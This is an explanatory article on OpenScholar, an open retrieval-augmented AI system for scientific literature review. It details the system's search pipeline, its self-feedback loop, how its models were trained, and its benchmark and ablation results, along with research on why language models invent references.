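# OpenScholar, an open AI system for reviewing scientific literature

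## What OpenScholar is and the problem it addresses

OpenScholar is an open-source AI system that answers research questions from the scientific literature. It searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, selects relevant passages, and writes an answer that cites the papers it used. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built it with partners at four other American universities and Meta. The journal *Nature* published their article about it on 4 February 2026.

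Price's *Journal Article* (2026) reprints the OpenScholar paper's abstract on the library news site infoDOCKET. The OpenScholar team tested the system on ScholarQABench, a set of questions and scoring methods they built for the purpose. They report that its answers scored 6.1 points higher for correctness than those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and 5.5 points higher than those of PaperQA2, another AI tool for literature review. They also report that its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while 78 to 90% of GPT-4o's were "hallucinated", meaning false but presented as fact. Scientists who compared answers side by side preferred OpenScholar's to those written by experts 51% of the time, or 70% when OpenScholar used GPT-4o to write its answers. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone to the experts' 32% of the time. The team does not claim that such systems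 can fully automate literature review, a caveat that also appears in the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

The system is older than the *Nature* article. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, or paper made public before peer review, first described it in November 2024. A free online demo opened the same month, and the launch post of 19 November, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024), called it a research prototype.

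Akari Asai, the lead author, was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The senior author, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, holds posts at both the university and Ai2. In *Interview with Akari Asai* (Scallan, 2026), Asai described OpenScholar as the main application of her dissertation, which argued that language models should work with outside sources of knowledge. She said that when she started, most people in the field expected larger models alone to solve the problem of false facts. Asai told the University of Washington's press office that the team first tried pairing a model with Google's search data, but it could cite marginal papers, only one paper, or a random blog post. Because of these problems, the team decided to ground the system in scientific papers.

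### Why a language model invents references

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to follow the words so far. The calculation uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished model has no copy of the training text, only what its parameters retain from it. When it answers without looking anything up, people say it answers from memory.

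This process is poorly suited to references because a citation's rigid format is easy to imitate and its parts are easy to recombine. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, gives an example from marketing research. Asked for recent papers on a way of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, listed an article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who have published together, the journal is real, and a genuine paper has "RFM and CLV" in its title.

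Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern and the volume and page numbers of journal articles mostly don't either, so a model has to memorize them. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive that the hallucination rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one would expect the model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

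Further training could teach the model to output "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most of the tests that developers use give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher. When they asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

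If this account is right, a model should do best on famous papers, and Niimi's results are consistent with this. Of 100 references that GPT-4.1 produced across 20 computer science topics, 81 corresponded at least partly to a real paper. Among those, the details were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,000 citations they matched the real paper's almost word for word. The sample is small and covers only one model, but the pattern is a problem for anyone writing a literature review, who probably knows the famous papers already and wants help with the obscure ones.

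Recent papers are harder still, because a model's training data stop at some date. GPT-4o's pre-training data end in October 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), so it could not have learned about later papers from that stage of training. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models from different companies generate computer science references, and checked about 332,000 of them against bibliographic databases and the web. The share they classed as invented rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for references dated 2025. Across models, it ranged from 14% for the best to 95% for the worst.

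A fabricated citation refers to a paper that does not exist, which a reader can discover with a quick search. An unsupported citation is harder to notice because the paper is real, and the reader has to read some of it to find that it does not support the statement citing it.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

OpenScholar addresses both the invented references and the missing recent papers with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches relevant texts and a language model then writes its answer from them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They combined the knowledge in a model's parameters with a separate store of documents that people can inspect and revise directly, and showed that replacing the store updates what the system can answer.

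Asai and colleagues write the task as a formula:

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- x is the user's question.
- D is the datastore, the collection of papers that OpenScholar searches, cut into passages of 250 words.
- R is the retriever, which takes the question and the datastore and returns a limited number of passages.
- G is the generator, the language model that does the writing. Its input is the question together with the retrieved passages.
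- y is the answer.
- C is the list of citations in the answer, each of which should correspond to a specific retrieved passage.

In the same notation, a model answering from memory would be y, C = G(x). The output looks the same to the reader, but the citations in C don't correspond to any passages supplied to the model. With R and D, a reader can trace a citation back to the text the model was given. The formula with R and D describes one pass. OpenScholar adds self-feedback, in which the model criticises its draft, searches again if needed and revises.

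Retrieval also makes a system less dependent on its model's training date, since adding papers to a datastore is much easier than retraining a model. The demo's datastore ran to October 2024, but in the preprint's tests the team used an earlier version that ended in January 2023, nine months before GPT-4o's training data did. In those tests, OpenScholar could find newer papers only through the live searches it runs alongside the datastore.

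Asai and colleagues instruct the model to write from the passages, but it can still produce a reference from its training data, or a blend of several. Asai acknowledged in the launch post that this sometimes happened, and that the resulting citation might not correspond to any real paper. Xu and colleagues found no consistent drop in invented references when they turned on web search for their 13 models and prompted them to reason step by step. How much search helps must depend a good deal on what it returns and how closely the model keeps to it.

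The papers in OpenScholar's datastore, D, are all open access. The standard definition comes from the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*, which a group of academics, publishers and campaigners signed in February 2002. Under it, a paper is open access if it is free on the public internet and anyone may read, download, copy, distribute and index it, or pass it "as data to software". Authors can make a paper open access by depositing a copy in an open archive or by publishing in a journal that charges readers nothing. Some people also use the term for any paper that is free to read, whatever its licence. The permission to pass papers to software matters most here, because OpenScholar stores and processes their main text as well as their titles and abstracts. Ai2 left paywalled papers out of the datastore to respect licences and copyright, which weakens the system in fields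 that publish mostly in subscription journals.

### The versions and their figures

Any capable language model can serve as the generator, G, and Asai and colleagues tested three. OpenScholar-8B is the fully open version. The team made its 8-billion-parameter generator by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, partly on examples from OpenScholar's own process. OpenScholar-70B uses Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B without that extra training. OpenScholar-GPT-4o uses GPT-4o in the same process of search and revision, so its generator belongs to OpenAI and is not open.

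The correctness scores below come from the preprint and are out of 100. They cover 100 computer science questions that each require several papers to answer. The shares in the last column come from the *Nature* abstract.

| System | Model that writes the answer | Correctness | Preferred to experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | Llama 3.1 8B with further training | 51.1 | 51% |
| OpenScholar-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 52.5 | no expert comparison |
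| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 57.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o, from memory | 45.0 | 32% |
| PaperQA2 | GPT-4o, with PaperQA2's own process | 45.6 | no expert comparison |

The leads of 6.1 and 5.5 are therefore for OpenScholar-8B, as is the 51%. The *Nature* abstract gives the leads as percentages, but they are differences in points. The lead over GPT-4o is nearer 14% of GPT-4o's score. (The preprint's abstract gave 5% and 7%, which do not match its own table.) The 70% is for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, as is the 12% gain in correctness over GPT-4o alone that the *Nature* abstract reports. That gain is also a difference in points, 12.7 in the preprint.

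Some accounts blur the distinction between OpenScholar's versions. Nature Asia reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' "around 50% to 70% of the time", without separating the versions. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) wrongly presents ScholarQABench as a "spin-off version" of OpenScholar and assigns it the 70%. ScholarQABench is the benchmark, and the figure is OpenScholar-GPT-4o's. The difference matters for the claim that an open system matches experts, because the version that experts clearly favoured uses a commercial model, while the fully open version came out ahead in about half of the comparisons.

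### GPT-4o as a yardstick

GPT-4o was an old model by the time *Nature* published the article. The preprint's tests used the release of 13 May 2024, without search. On 29 January 2026, six days before publication, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February, although developers could still use the model through its API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. OpenAI and other companies had also added search-based research tools to their products by then. The comparison with GPT-4o is good evidence of what retrieval adds to a model of that generation, but much weaker evidence of how OpenScholar compared with the tools available to scientists in 2026.

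Later models also invent fewer references when they work from memory, at least under favourable conditions. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without access to search. They matched 78.3% of the references to a real publication when the model ran at low reasoning effort (a setting for how much computation it uses before answering) and 84.8% at high effort. Some of the remainder may be real papers that the matching missed. But the 1,000 papers all came from leading journals and dated from 1999 to 2021, so the model was mostly working on topics that its training data covered. Xu and colleagues asked the earlier GPT-5 for references by research field, without providing an abstract,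 and classed 51% of the references it gave as invented.

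## How it finds relevant passages

OpenScholar narrows a datastore of about 234 million passages down to the ten that its language model uses to write an answer. A fast model, the retriever, picks 100 candidates from the datastore, and two live searches add more. A slower model, the reranker, then scores each candidate against the question, and the system keeps the best. The language model doesn't receive the other passages, so the search limits how good the answer can be.

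### The datastore

The papers come from peS2o, a collection that Ai2 prepared for training language models. Soldaini and Lo (2023) describe how they cleaned it in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)*. They used software to extract the headings and paragraphs of each full text, and removed figures, tables and reference lists. They kept only English papers from after 1969, because the text of older papers often comes from scans with errors that can't be fixed. The datastore therefore lacks papers in other languages and findings that appear only in tables.

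Most of the "45 million papers" are probably just titles and abstracts. The team used two versions of peS2o. Soldaini and Lo report that the older one, version 2, has 39.0 million documents, of which 8.3 million are full texts and 30.7 million have only a title and abstract. The full texts average around 4,400 words and the abstracts around 190, so the full texts supply about 86% of the words. Version 3 has 45 million papers split into 234 million passages. That is about five passages per paper, while a full text of average length would fill 18. If the typical lengths haven't changed, roughly a quarter of the papers in version 3 have their full text.

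To make the passages, Asai and colleagues cut each text into blocks of 250 words, counting words by the spaces between them, and put the paper's title in front of every block. A block can start or stop in the middle of a sentence. The title helps because a block from deep inside a paper may refer only to "our method" or "the second experiment", with no sign of the subject. (The preprint gives the total as 234 million passages in one place and 237 million in another, and the launch post rounds it to 250 million.)

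The case for such a large datastore comes from earlier work by some of the same people. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from websites, books, scientific papers and other sources, and tested language models with larger and larger shares of it. On trivia and other questions of factual recall, accuracy kept rising as the datastore grew, and a small model with the datastore beat a larger model without it. Results were mixed on medical exam questions, which depend more on reasoning. The questions were all short and had known answers, so the study is only indirect evidence that a larger datastore helps with literature reviews.

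The preprint's benchmark runs used version 2, which ends in January 2023, so the system searched 39 million papers, not 45 million, to get its reported scores. Asai and colleagues say they built their benchmark and models before version 3 existed. They also ran the same computer science questions on both versions and compared the publication years of the top 20 papers. With version 3, many of the papers were from 2023 and 2024, even though the retriever was trained only on version 2. The team can evidently add new papers without retraining the retriever. The comparison doesn't show whether the answers improved.

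### The retriever

The retriever is a bi-encoder, a model that turns any text into a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length. Training adjusts the model so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The vector for a text is also called its embedding. In symbols, the retriever scores a passage like this:

score(q, p) = E(q) · E(p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage and E is the retriever. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A higher total means a closer match.

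The method is fast because E(p) does not depend on the question, so the team could compute and store the vectors for all the passages in advance. When a question arrives, the retriever processes only the question, and the rest is simple arithmetic on the stored vectors. The model is also small, with 110 million parameters. The main practical difficulty is the size of the index, which needs a lot of memory. Asai and colleagues say in their code documentation that they ran the retrieval step separately, ahead of time, for their main experiments.

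This independence also makes the method crude. The retriever encodes each passage without reference to any question, so it uses the same vector for every question. If one sentence in a 250-word passage answers the question and the rest is about something else, the vector mostly reflects the rest. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of retrieval methods, calls this an information bottleneck because the model must compress a text of any length into a vector of fixed size.

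The length of the vectors also sets a mathematical limit on which groups of documents can rank first. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any given length, one can construct a collection in which some combination of documents is the right answer to a question, but no question vector will rank exactly those documents first. The paper also includes a test based on this result, with very simple questions, which even the best embedding models failed. OpenScholar is partly protected because it takes 100 passages from the retriever and needs only ten, so a relevant passage ranked 80th still reaches the reranker. A passage ranked 101st does not, and only the live searches might bring the paper back.

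Asai and colleagues started from Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, and trained it further because such models often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The training needs no human labels. It adjusts the model so that the vectors of two snippets from the same document become closer to each other than to the vectors of snippets from other documents. The team ran 500,000 steps with 4,096 examples each, about two billion examples in total. The preprint's main text mentions only peS2o as training material, but its appendix and Ai2's model card also list CCNews, a collection of news articles, and Proofpile2, which is largely mathematical text.

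Contriever was not a new model by 2024, but Shao and colleagues had found that a version of it matched or outperformed newer, larger retrievers. The public demo used a different retriever, which Asai and colleagues describe as "sparse-dense". This normally means that it combines matching words with comparing vectors. The demo's search therefore differed somewhat from the one tested in the preprint. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the institute later opened its full-text index to outside developers.

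### The live searches

OpenScholar also searches beyond its datastore, using Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for academic papers. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and Authur, 2023) reports that the search engine covered more than 200 million papers. Long questions work poorly in its search interface, so the language model that will write the answer first turns the question into keywords. For each set of keywords, OpenScholar takes the ten most cited papers and adds their abstracts to the candidates.

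The other live search sends the original question to the web search engine You.com, restricted to academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed, and takes the top ten results. OpenScholar adds the full text of open-access papers and only the abstracts of the rest. For the preprint's tests, the team capped the number of papers from the web search and Semantic Scholar at ten.

The live searches make the system harder to reproduce. Anyone can download the datastore and search the same passages, but the results from Semantic Scholar and You.com change over time. The team has released its own retrieval results, which lets others repeat the original experiments.

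### The reranker

After the searches, OpenScholar has more than 100 candidate passages, and sometimes as many as a thousand. Giving them all to the language model would be slow and could make the answer worse. Asai and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B wrote more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but did worse with more than ten.

The reranker has the job of choosing. It is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together as a single input and returns a relevance score:

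score(q, p) = F(q, p)

The reranker processes the question and a candidate passage together, so each word of the question can affect how it treats each word of the passage. Suppose someone asks how artificial light affects the navigation of migrating birds, and one candidate describes light-level geolocators, small devices that record daylight so that researchers can work out where a bird has been. The passage's vector may well be close to the question's, because both texts concern birds, migration, light and location. But the passage describes light as part of a measuring method and doesn't cover how artificial light affects birds. The reranker has a much better chance of detecting this difference than a comparison of vectors does.

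Nobody can compute F in advance, because it depends on the question. To rerank the whole datastore, OpenScholar would have to run a model with 340 million parameters 234 million times for every question. At an assumed speed of 1,000 passages a second, that would take 65 hours, while reranking 200 candidates would take a fifth of a second. OpenScholar therefore uses the crude method on the whole datastore and the accurate one only on a short list. When the team removed the reranker, scores fell, especially those for citations.

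The starting point was bge-reranker-large, an existing open model, as Ai2's *OpenScholar Reranker* states. To adapt it to scientific papers, the team needed examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and had a larger language model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, produce them:

1. The team picked abstracts from peS2o at random and generated a question from each.
2. They retrieved the top ten passages for each question.
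3. Llama 3 70B rated the relevance of every passage from 1 to 5.
4. Passages with a 4 or 5 became positive examples, and those with a 1 or 2 became negative ones. The team threw out the 3s.

They then trained the reranker on these examples, in five passes through the full set. Dropping the 3s presumably gave it a clearer distinction to learn. The choice of passages also helped, because all of them had come up in a search for the question, so the negative examples were near misses of the kind the reranker has to reject in use. A random passage from 45 million papers would nearly always be obviously irrelevant.

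The reranker was trained on relevance ratings from Llama 3 70B, a model about 200 times larger, rather than from scientists. If Llama 3 70B tended to overrate passages that merely repeat the question's terms, the reranker probably learned to do the same. The training questions were also generated from abstracts, so they are likely to share the abstracts' vocabulary, while a researcher new to a topic may not know the usual terms.

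### The final filters

Two more rules affect which passages reach the language model. OpenScholar takes at most three from any one paper, which stops a single long article from filling the list. It also gives a bonus to papers with many citations. In the code, the calculation is:

final score = F(q, p) + c / c_max

Here c is the citation count of the passage's paper, and c_max is the highest count among the candidates' papers. The bonus therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

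A paper's citation bonus therefore depends on what else the search has found. A paper with 500 citations gets the full point if no other candidate has more, but only 0.01 if another has 50,000. The reranker's scores have no fixed range, so the bonus can decide the order of passages with similar scores but won't make up for a score far below the rest. Users who run the code themselves can also set a minimum number of citations, which is off by default.

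The system then passes the top ten passages to the language model. For benchmark questions about a single paper, the team used five.

### An invented example

The following example uses the question about birds, and all of its papers and numbers are invented.

A researcher asks, "How does artificial light at night affect the navigation of migrating birds?" The retriever encodes the question and returns 100 passages from the datastore. Most are about birds and lit buildings, but the passage on geolocators is also among them. Meanwhile, the language model produces three sets of keywords for Semantic Scholar: "artificial light at night birds", "nocturnal bird migration" and "light pollution avian navigation". Each search returns ten abstracts. Six of the 30 are duplicates, which leaves 24.

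The web search finds ten papers. Four are open access and provide 70 passages between them, and the other six provide an abstract each. OpenScholar now has 200 candidates. (It would have fewer under the cap from the preprint's tests.)

The reranker scores all 200 passages against the question and ranks the geolocator passage near the bottom. Five of the best passages come from the same long article, so the system keeps only three of them. It has now filled eight of the ten places and will choose the last two from three passages. The most cited paper among the candidates has 1,200 citations.

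| Source of the passage | Reranker's score | Citations | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar study, 2021 | 4.1 | 60 | 0.050 | 4.150 |
| Field experiment, 2024 | 3.9 | 6 | 0.005 | 3.905 |
| Well-known review, 2004 | 3.6 | 1,200 | 1.000 | 4.600 |

By the reranker's scores alone, the radar study and the field experiment would take the two places. The bonus moves the review to the top and pushes out the field experiment, so the language model doesn't receive the newest evidence, even though the reranker scored it higher than the review.

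### Why citation counts favour older work

Papers collect citations over years, so a citation count reflects a paper's age as well as its influence. A paper from last month has almost none, however good it is. Counts also depend on the size of the field, because more researchers could cite a paper in a large field than in a small one.

OpenScholar uses citation counts at two points, and the earlier one may matter more. It first uses them to rank Semantic Scholar search results, which determines which papers it finds. The later citation bonus only reorders passages it has already found. If 400 papers match a set of keywords and OpenScholar takes the ten most cited, a recent paper has little chance of being included. In the preprint's tests, this worked against the purpose of the live searches, which were the only possible source of newer papers. The web search does not select papers by citation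 count, so it was probably the better route to recent work.

There is still a reasonable argument for using citation counts. They are easy to obtain and are a sign that other researchers have found a paper useful, so they may help exclude the marginal papers that the team's early Google-based version could cite. Someone new to a field usually wants the standard works, and a review without them looks incomplete.

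The experts who judged OpenScholar's answers for the preprint noticed that some of the papers it chose were outdated, or less relevant than more representative work. Asai gives an example in the launch post. When asked about large foundation models in robotics, the demo cited a paper on a model with 307 million parameters, even though one with 55 billion already existed.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the citation counts. Asai also reports a nearly opposite failure, in which OpenScholar describes a method but cites a later paper that mentions it, rather than the paper that introduced it. The original paper will often have more citations, so the bonus should have helped it. Perhaps it never reached the reranker, or the later paper described the method in words closer to the question. The team tested the system without the reranker, but did not test the effect of removing only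 the citation bonus.

Asai and colleagues suggest that the search could also consider how recent a paper is and how papers cite one another. The citation network holds information that a citation count doesn't include. For example, if several of the retrieved papers cite the same earlier one for a method, a system could follow those links to the original, even if its text matches the question poorly. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *SciRAG* that retrieval systems for scientific papers often overlook the structure of the citation network, and they present an open-source system designed to use it.

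## How it drafts, checks and revises an answer

Once OpenScholar has its ten passages, its language model drafts an answer, then criticises and revises that draft. Basic retrieval systems stop at the first draft. Asai and colleagues added the extra steps because an answer written in one pass may contain claims that the passages don't support, and may be incomplete if the first search missed something.

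### The loop

1. The model receives the question and the passages, and writes a first draft. Numbered markers in the text show which passage each citation refers to.
2. The model writes up to three sentences of feedback on the draft. If one of them names missing content, the model also writes a search query.
3. The model revises the draft once for each sentence of feedback. If the sentence came with a query, OpenScholar searches first and adds what it finds to the passages.
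4. The model goes through the finished answer, looks for scientific claims without a proper citation, and adds citations from the passages.

In the notation used earlier, the first revision is:

y₁ = G(x, y₀, f₁, P)

Here y₀ is the first draft, f₁ is the first sentence of feedback, and P is the set of passages, including any new ones. The second revision uses y₁ and f₂ in the same way.

The feedback is ordinary text, so it can concern anything from paragraph order to a missing topic. Asai's earlier system, Self-RAG, used a fixed set of feedback signals. In an example from the preprint, the feedback is that an answer "only includes empirical results on QA tasks" (question answering) and should add results from other types of task, which would lead to a new search.

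The model writes all its feedback at the start, about the first draft. Writing new feedback after each revision would take longer, and the team found that the feedback sentences often addressed different aspects of the answer anyway. The drawback is that no feedback covers the revisions. If the second revision introduces a mistake or repeats a paragraph, only the final check remains, and it deals with citations.

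The loop ends when the model has worked through its list, whether or not the answer is good. The limit of three sentences is meant to save time. With three revisions, the model runs about six times per answer, compared with once in a basic system.

According to the preprint, the new searches use the same process as the original one. The code has a separate setting that turns on Semantic Scholar for this step, and Asai and colleagues' example command for the full process includes it. For the main experiments, the team retrieved the first set of passages ahead of time, so the later searches may have relied mostly on Semantic Scholar, which favors highly cited papers.

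These searches can fill only gaps that the model detects using the question, the passages and whatever it retains from training. If a line of research is missing from all three, the feedback is unlikely to prompt a search for it.

### The bird example, continued

This example continues the invented question about artificial light and migrating birds, and its papers and findings are also invented. OpenScholar has selected ten passages, including some from the well-known 2004 review and the 2021 radar study. It left out the 2024 field experiment because of the citation bonus.

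The first draft makes three claims:

- Lit buildings attract birds that migrate at night. (It cites the review.)
- Birds often circle above bright lights instead of flying on. (It cites the radar study.)
- Light disorients young birds more than adults. (It cites nothing.)

The model then writes three sentences of feedback. The first is that the draft needs evidence on whether the colour of the light matters, with the search query "light colour bird orientation". The second is that the draft relies on observations and should include experiments, with the query "artificial light field experiment migrating birds". The third is that the link between attraction and circling should be clearer, which needs no search.

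For the first revision, OpenScholar finds a laboratory study in which caged birds kept their direction under green light but lost it under red. The model adds a sentence about the study and cites it. The second search returns the field experiment from 2024, which matches this narrower query better than it matched the original question, and the model adds that too. In the third revision, the model puts the claims about attraction and circling in one paragraph and explains how they are connected.

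In the final check, the model finds that the claim about young birds still has no citation. None of the passages compares young birds with adults, but one reports that most of the birds found dead at a lighthouse one autumn were young, so the model cites it. That passage doesn't support the claim, because if most of the birds migrating that autumn were young, most of the dead birds would be young even if light affected all ages equally.

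### What the citation check lets through

Leaving the sentence alone would have done less harm here, because readers would at least have seen that it had no citation. Deleting it would have been safer still, but the check does not delete sentences. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), another team's benchmark for systems that write research summaries, also describes the step as inserting citations "without removing content".

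A claim that the model produced from its training data, and that the passages don't support, can therefore reach the reader either without a citation or with one that doesn't support it. The second is a real risk because the preprint describes no repair other than adding a citation. The model also checks its own work against the same passages, so if it misinterpreted one while drafting, it may well do so again.

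Many sentences don't need a citation, such as definitions or sentences that introduce the next topic. Asai and colleagues also found that uncited sentences often had support from the citation in a neighbouring sentence. Deleting every uncited sentence would therefore remove a lot of good text. It might have been better to mark doubtful claims, which would warn readers without deleting anything.

The team warns in its preprint that OpenScholar can still produce factual errors and unsupported information, particularly with OpenScholar-8B, because the small model has less scientific knowledge and follows instructions less reliably. Asai also acknowledged that the model can cite papers from its training data. These citations don't appear as links in the demo, so an attentive user can spot them, but a citation to a retrieved paper is linked even when it doesn't fit the statement.

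### How the loop's outputs trained the 8B model

Small models are cheaper to run but worse at this kind of work, and there was little material to train them on. Most existing training data for scientific tasks dealt with a single paper and didn't involve searching a large collection. The team made its own data by running the loop with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. The aim was for the small model to write better answers even without the loop.

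The preprint describes the process as follows:

1. The team sampled a million abstracts from peS2o and looked up details such as each paper's year and citation count. From these they picked 10,000 papers published after 2017. (The preprint says in one place that they chose the most cited papers, and in another that they chose at random.)
2. A language model wrote questions based on each abstract, of a kind that might need several papers to answer.
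3. Llama 3.1 70B answered the questions using the full loop, and the team kept the drafts and feedback as well as the final answers.
4. The same model compared each final answer with its first draft, and the team kept whichever it judged better.
5. The model scored the remaining answers out of 5 for organisation, and again for factual precision and citation accuracy. The team discarded any answer that scored below 4.5 on either.

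By the model's own ratings, its revisions usually improved the answer, but in the fourth step it rated the first draft above the final answer about 20% of the time. Asai and colleagues attribute these cases to excessive editing and to repetition that built up over several revisions.

OpenScholar compares the first draft with the revised answer only when producing training data. When a user asks a question, it delivers the revised answer even if the first draft was better. The 20% comes from Llama 3.1 70B on generated questions, and the rate for other models could be quite different. Still, running the model once more to compare the two versions might catch some of the bad revisions.

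Each run of the loop can provide several training examples, which can teach the model to answer a question, give feedback on a draft, or revise a draft using one sentence of feedback. The team found that including the intermediate steps in the training data helped small models write more effective feedback.

They added other material to make 130,135 examples in total. (The code documentation says "13k", presumably a missing zero.) The preprint's text describes the mix as half scientific and half general, and its chart gives these shares:

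| Type of example | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 53.8% | 70,000 |
| Checking scientific claims | 15.4% | 20,000 |
| Questions about one paper | 10.8% | 14,100 |
| Questions that need several papers | 9.1% | 11,800 |
| SciRIFF, an existing set of scientific tasks | 6.4% | 8,300 |
| Writing feedback | 2.5% | 3,300 |
| Revising a draft | 2.0% | 2,600 |

Fewer than one training example in ten is a literature question, the kind OpenScholar is meant for, and fewer than one in twenty teaches the model to criticise or revise answers. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B*, the general instructions come from Tulu 3, and the papers used for the training data date from no later than January 2023. The claim-checking examples were also generated, from abstracts of highly cited papers. The team left out data from the three existing question sets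 in ScholarQABench so that the model wouldn't train on material it would be tested on.

The preprint describes no check of the generated answers by scientists. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, chose between versions and scored them. A threshold of 4.5 out of 5 probably removes careless and badly organised answers, but it can't remove errors that Llama 3.1 70B fails to detect. The small model may have learned some of these errors.

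### Removing one part at a time

Asai and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and reran the 100 computer science questions to find out what each part contributes. The table gives correctness, which here measures how well an answer meets a rubric, and citation F1, which combines the share of statements that are properly cited with the share of citations that are appropriate. Both scores are out of 100 and come from the preprint.

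| Version tested | 8B: correctness | 8B: citation F1 | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without further training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without the citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The preprint gives no margins of error for the scores, and the team ran the models at a setting that makes the output partly random. The complete 8B version scores 51.3 for correctness here but 51.1 in the preprint's main results.

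The reranker has by far the largest effect on citations. Without it, citation F1 drops by 19.7 points in OpenScholar-8B and 16.6 in OpenScholar-GPT-4o. A model can't cite well from poor passages, however carefully it revises. The *Nature* abstract says the datastore, retriever and self-feedback loop improve existing models. It doesn't mention the reranker separately, although removing the reranker from OpenScholar-GPT-4o lowers correctness twice as much as removing self-feedback.

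The effect of self-feedback depends on the version. Removing it from OpenScholar-GPT-4o lowers correctness by 2.6 points and citation F1 by 8.5. Removing it from OpenScholar-8B hardly changes correctness and raises citation F1 by 2.3. Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit greatly from self-feedback. They report only "limited performance drops" when it is removed from the 8B model, although that model's citation F1 improved.

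One explanation is that the training, which aimed to get good answers without the loop, left little for the loop to improve. Another is that the 8B model is poor at criticising and revising. The team found that GPT-4o makes better use of feedback, and only 4.5% of the training examples covered these skills. The preprint does not compare the untrained Llama 3.1 8B with and without self-feedback. If the loop helped that model but not the trained one, the first explanation would be more likely.

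In either case, someone running OpenScholar-8B could reasonably turn self-feedback off. The code has a separate switch for it, and turning it off would avoid up to four of the six runs of the model. But the evidence covers only computer science questions and these two scores, and experts might still find the revised answers more complete.

Removing the citation check lowers citation F1 by 3.9 points in OpenScholar-8B and 8.9 in OpenScholar-GPT-4o. It also lowers correctness by about two points in each version, possibly because part of that score is given for citing sources. The F1 results are somewhat reassuring about the problem in the bird example. Inapt citations lower citation F1, so the check would be unlikely to raise it if most of the citations it added were bad.

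The main results allow a different comparison, which starts with the model alone and adds components. In "plain retrieval", the model receives the top passages and writes one answer. The team's code doesn't use the reranker in this version.

| Version tested | Llama 3.1 8B: correctness | Llama 3.1 8B: citation F1 | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.9 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 0.1 |
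| With plain retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| With the full process | 49.4 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| With the full process and further training | 51.3 | 47.9 | – | – |

Plain retrieval, which gives the model relevant text, is the simplest part of OpenScholar and brings the largest single gain in correctness for both GPT-4o and the 8B model. It accounts for 7.4 of the 12.7 points that GPT-4o gains from the system, and the reranker, the loop and the citation check together add the other 5.3. For the 8B model, plain retrieval adds 4.8 points, those three steps add 2.7 and the training adds 1.9. The three steps and the training matter relatively more for the 8B model's citations, where they add 16.2 and 5.6 points respectively.

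The parts also depend on one another. Without the reranker, OpenScholar-GPT-4o's correctness falls to 52.4, the same as with plain retrieval, even though self-feedback and the citation check still run. Its citation F1 is 22.9, below the 31.1 from plain retrieval. With poor passages, the extra steps don't improve correctness and may damage the citations, perhaps because each revision adds more claims that the passages can't support. The losses from removing each part therefore can't be added up to give the total benefit.

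### How many passages the models can use

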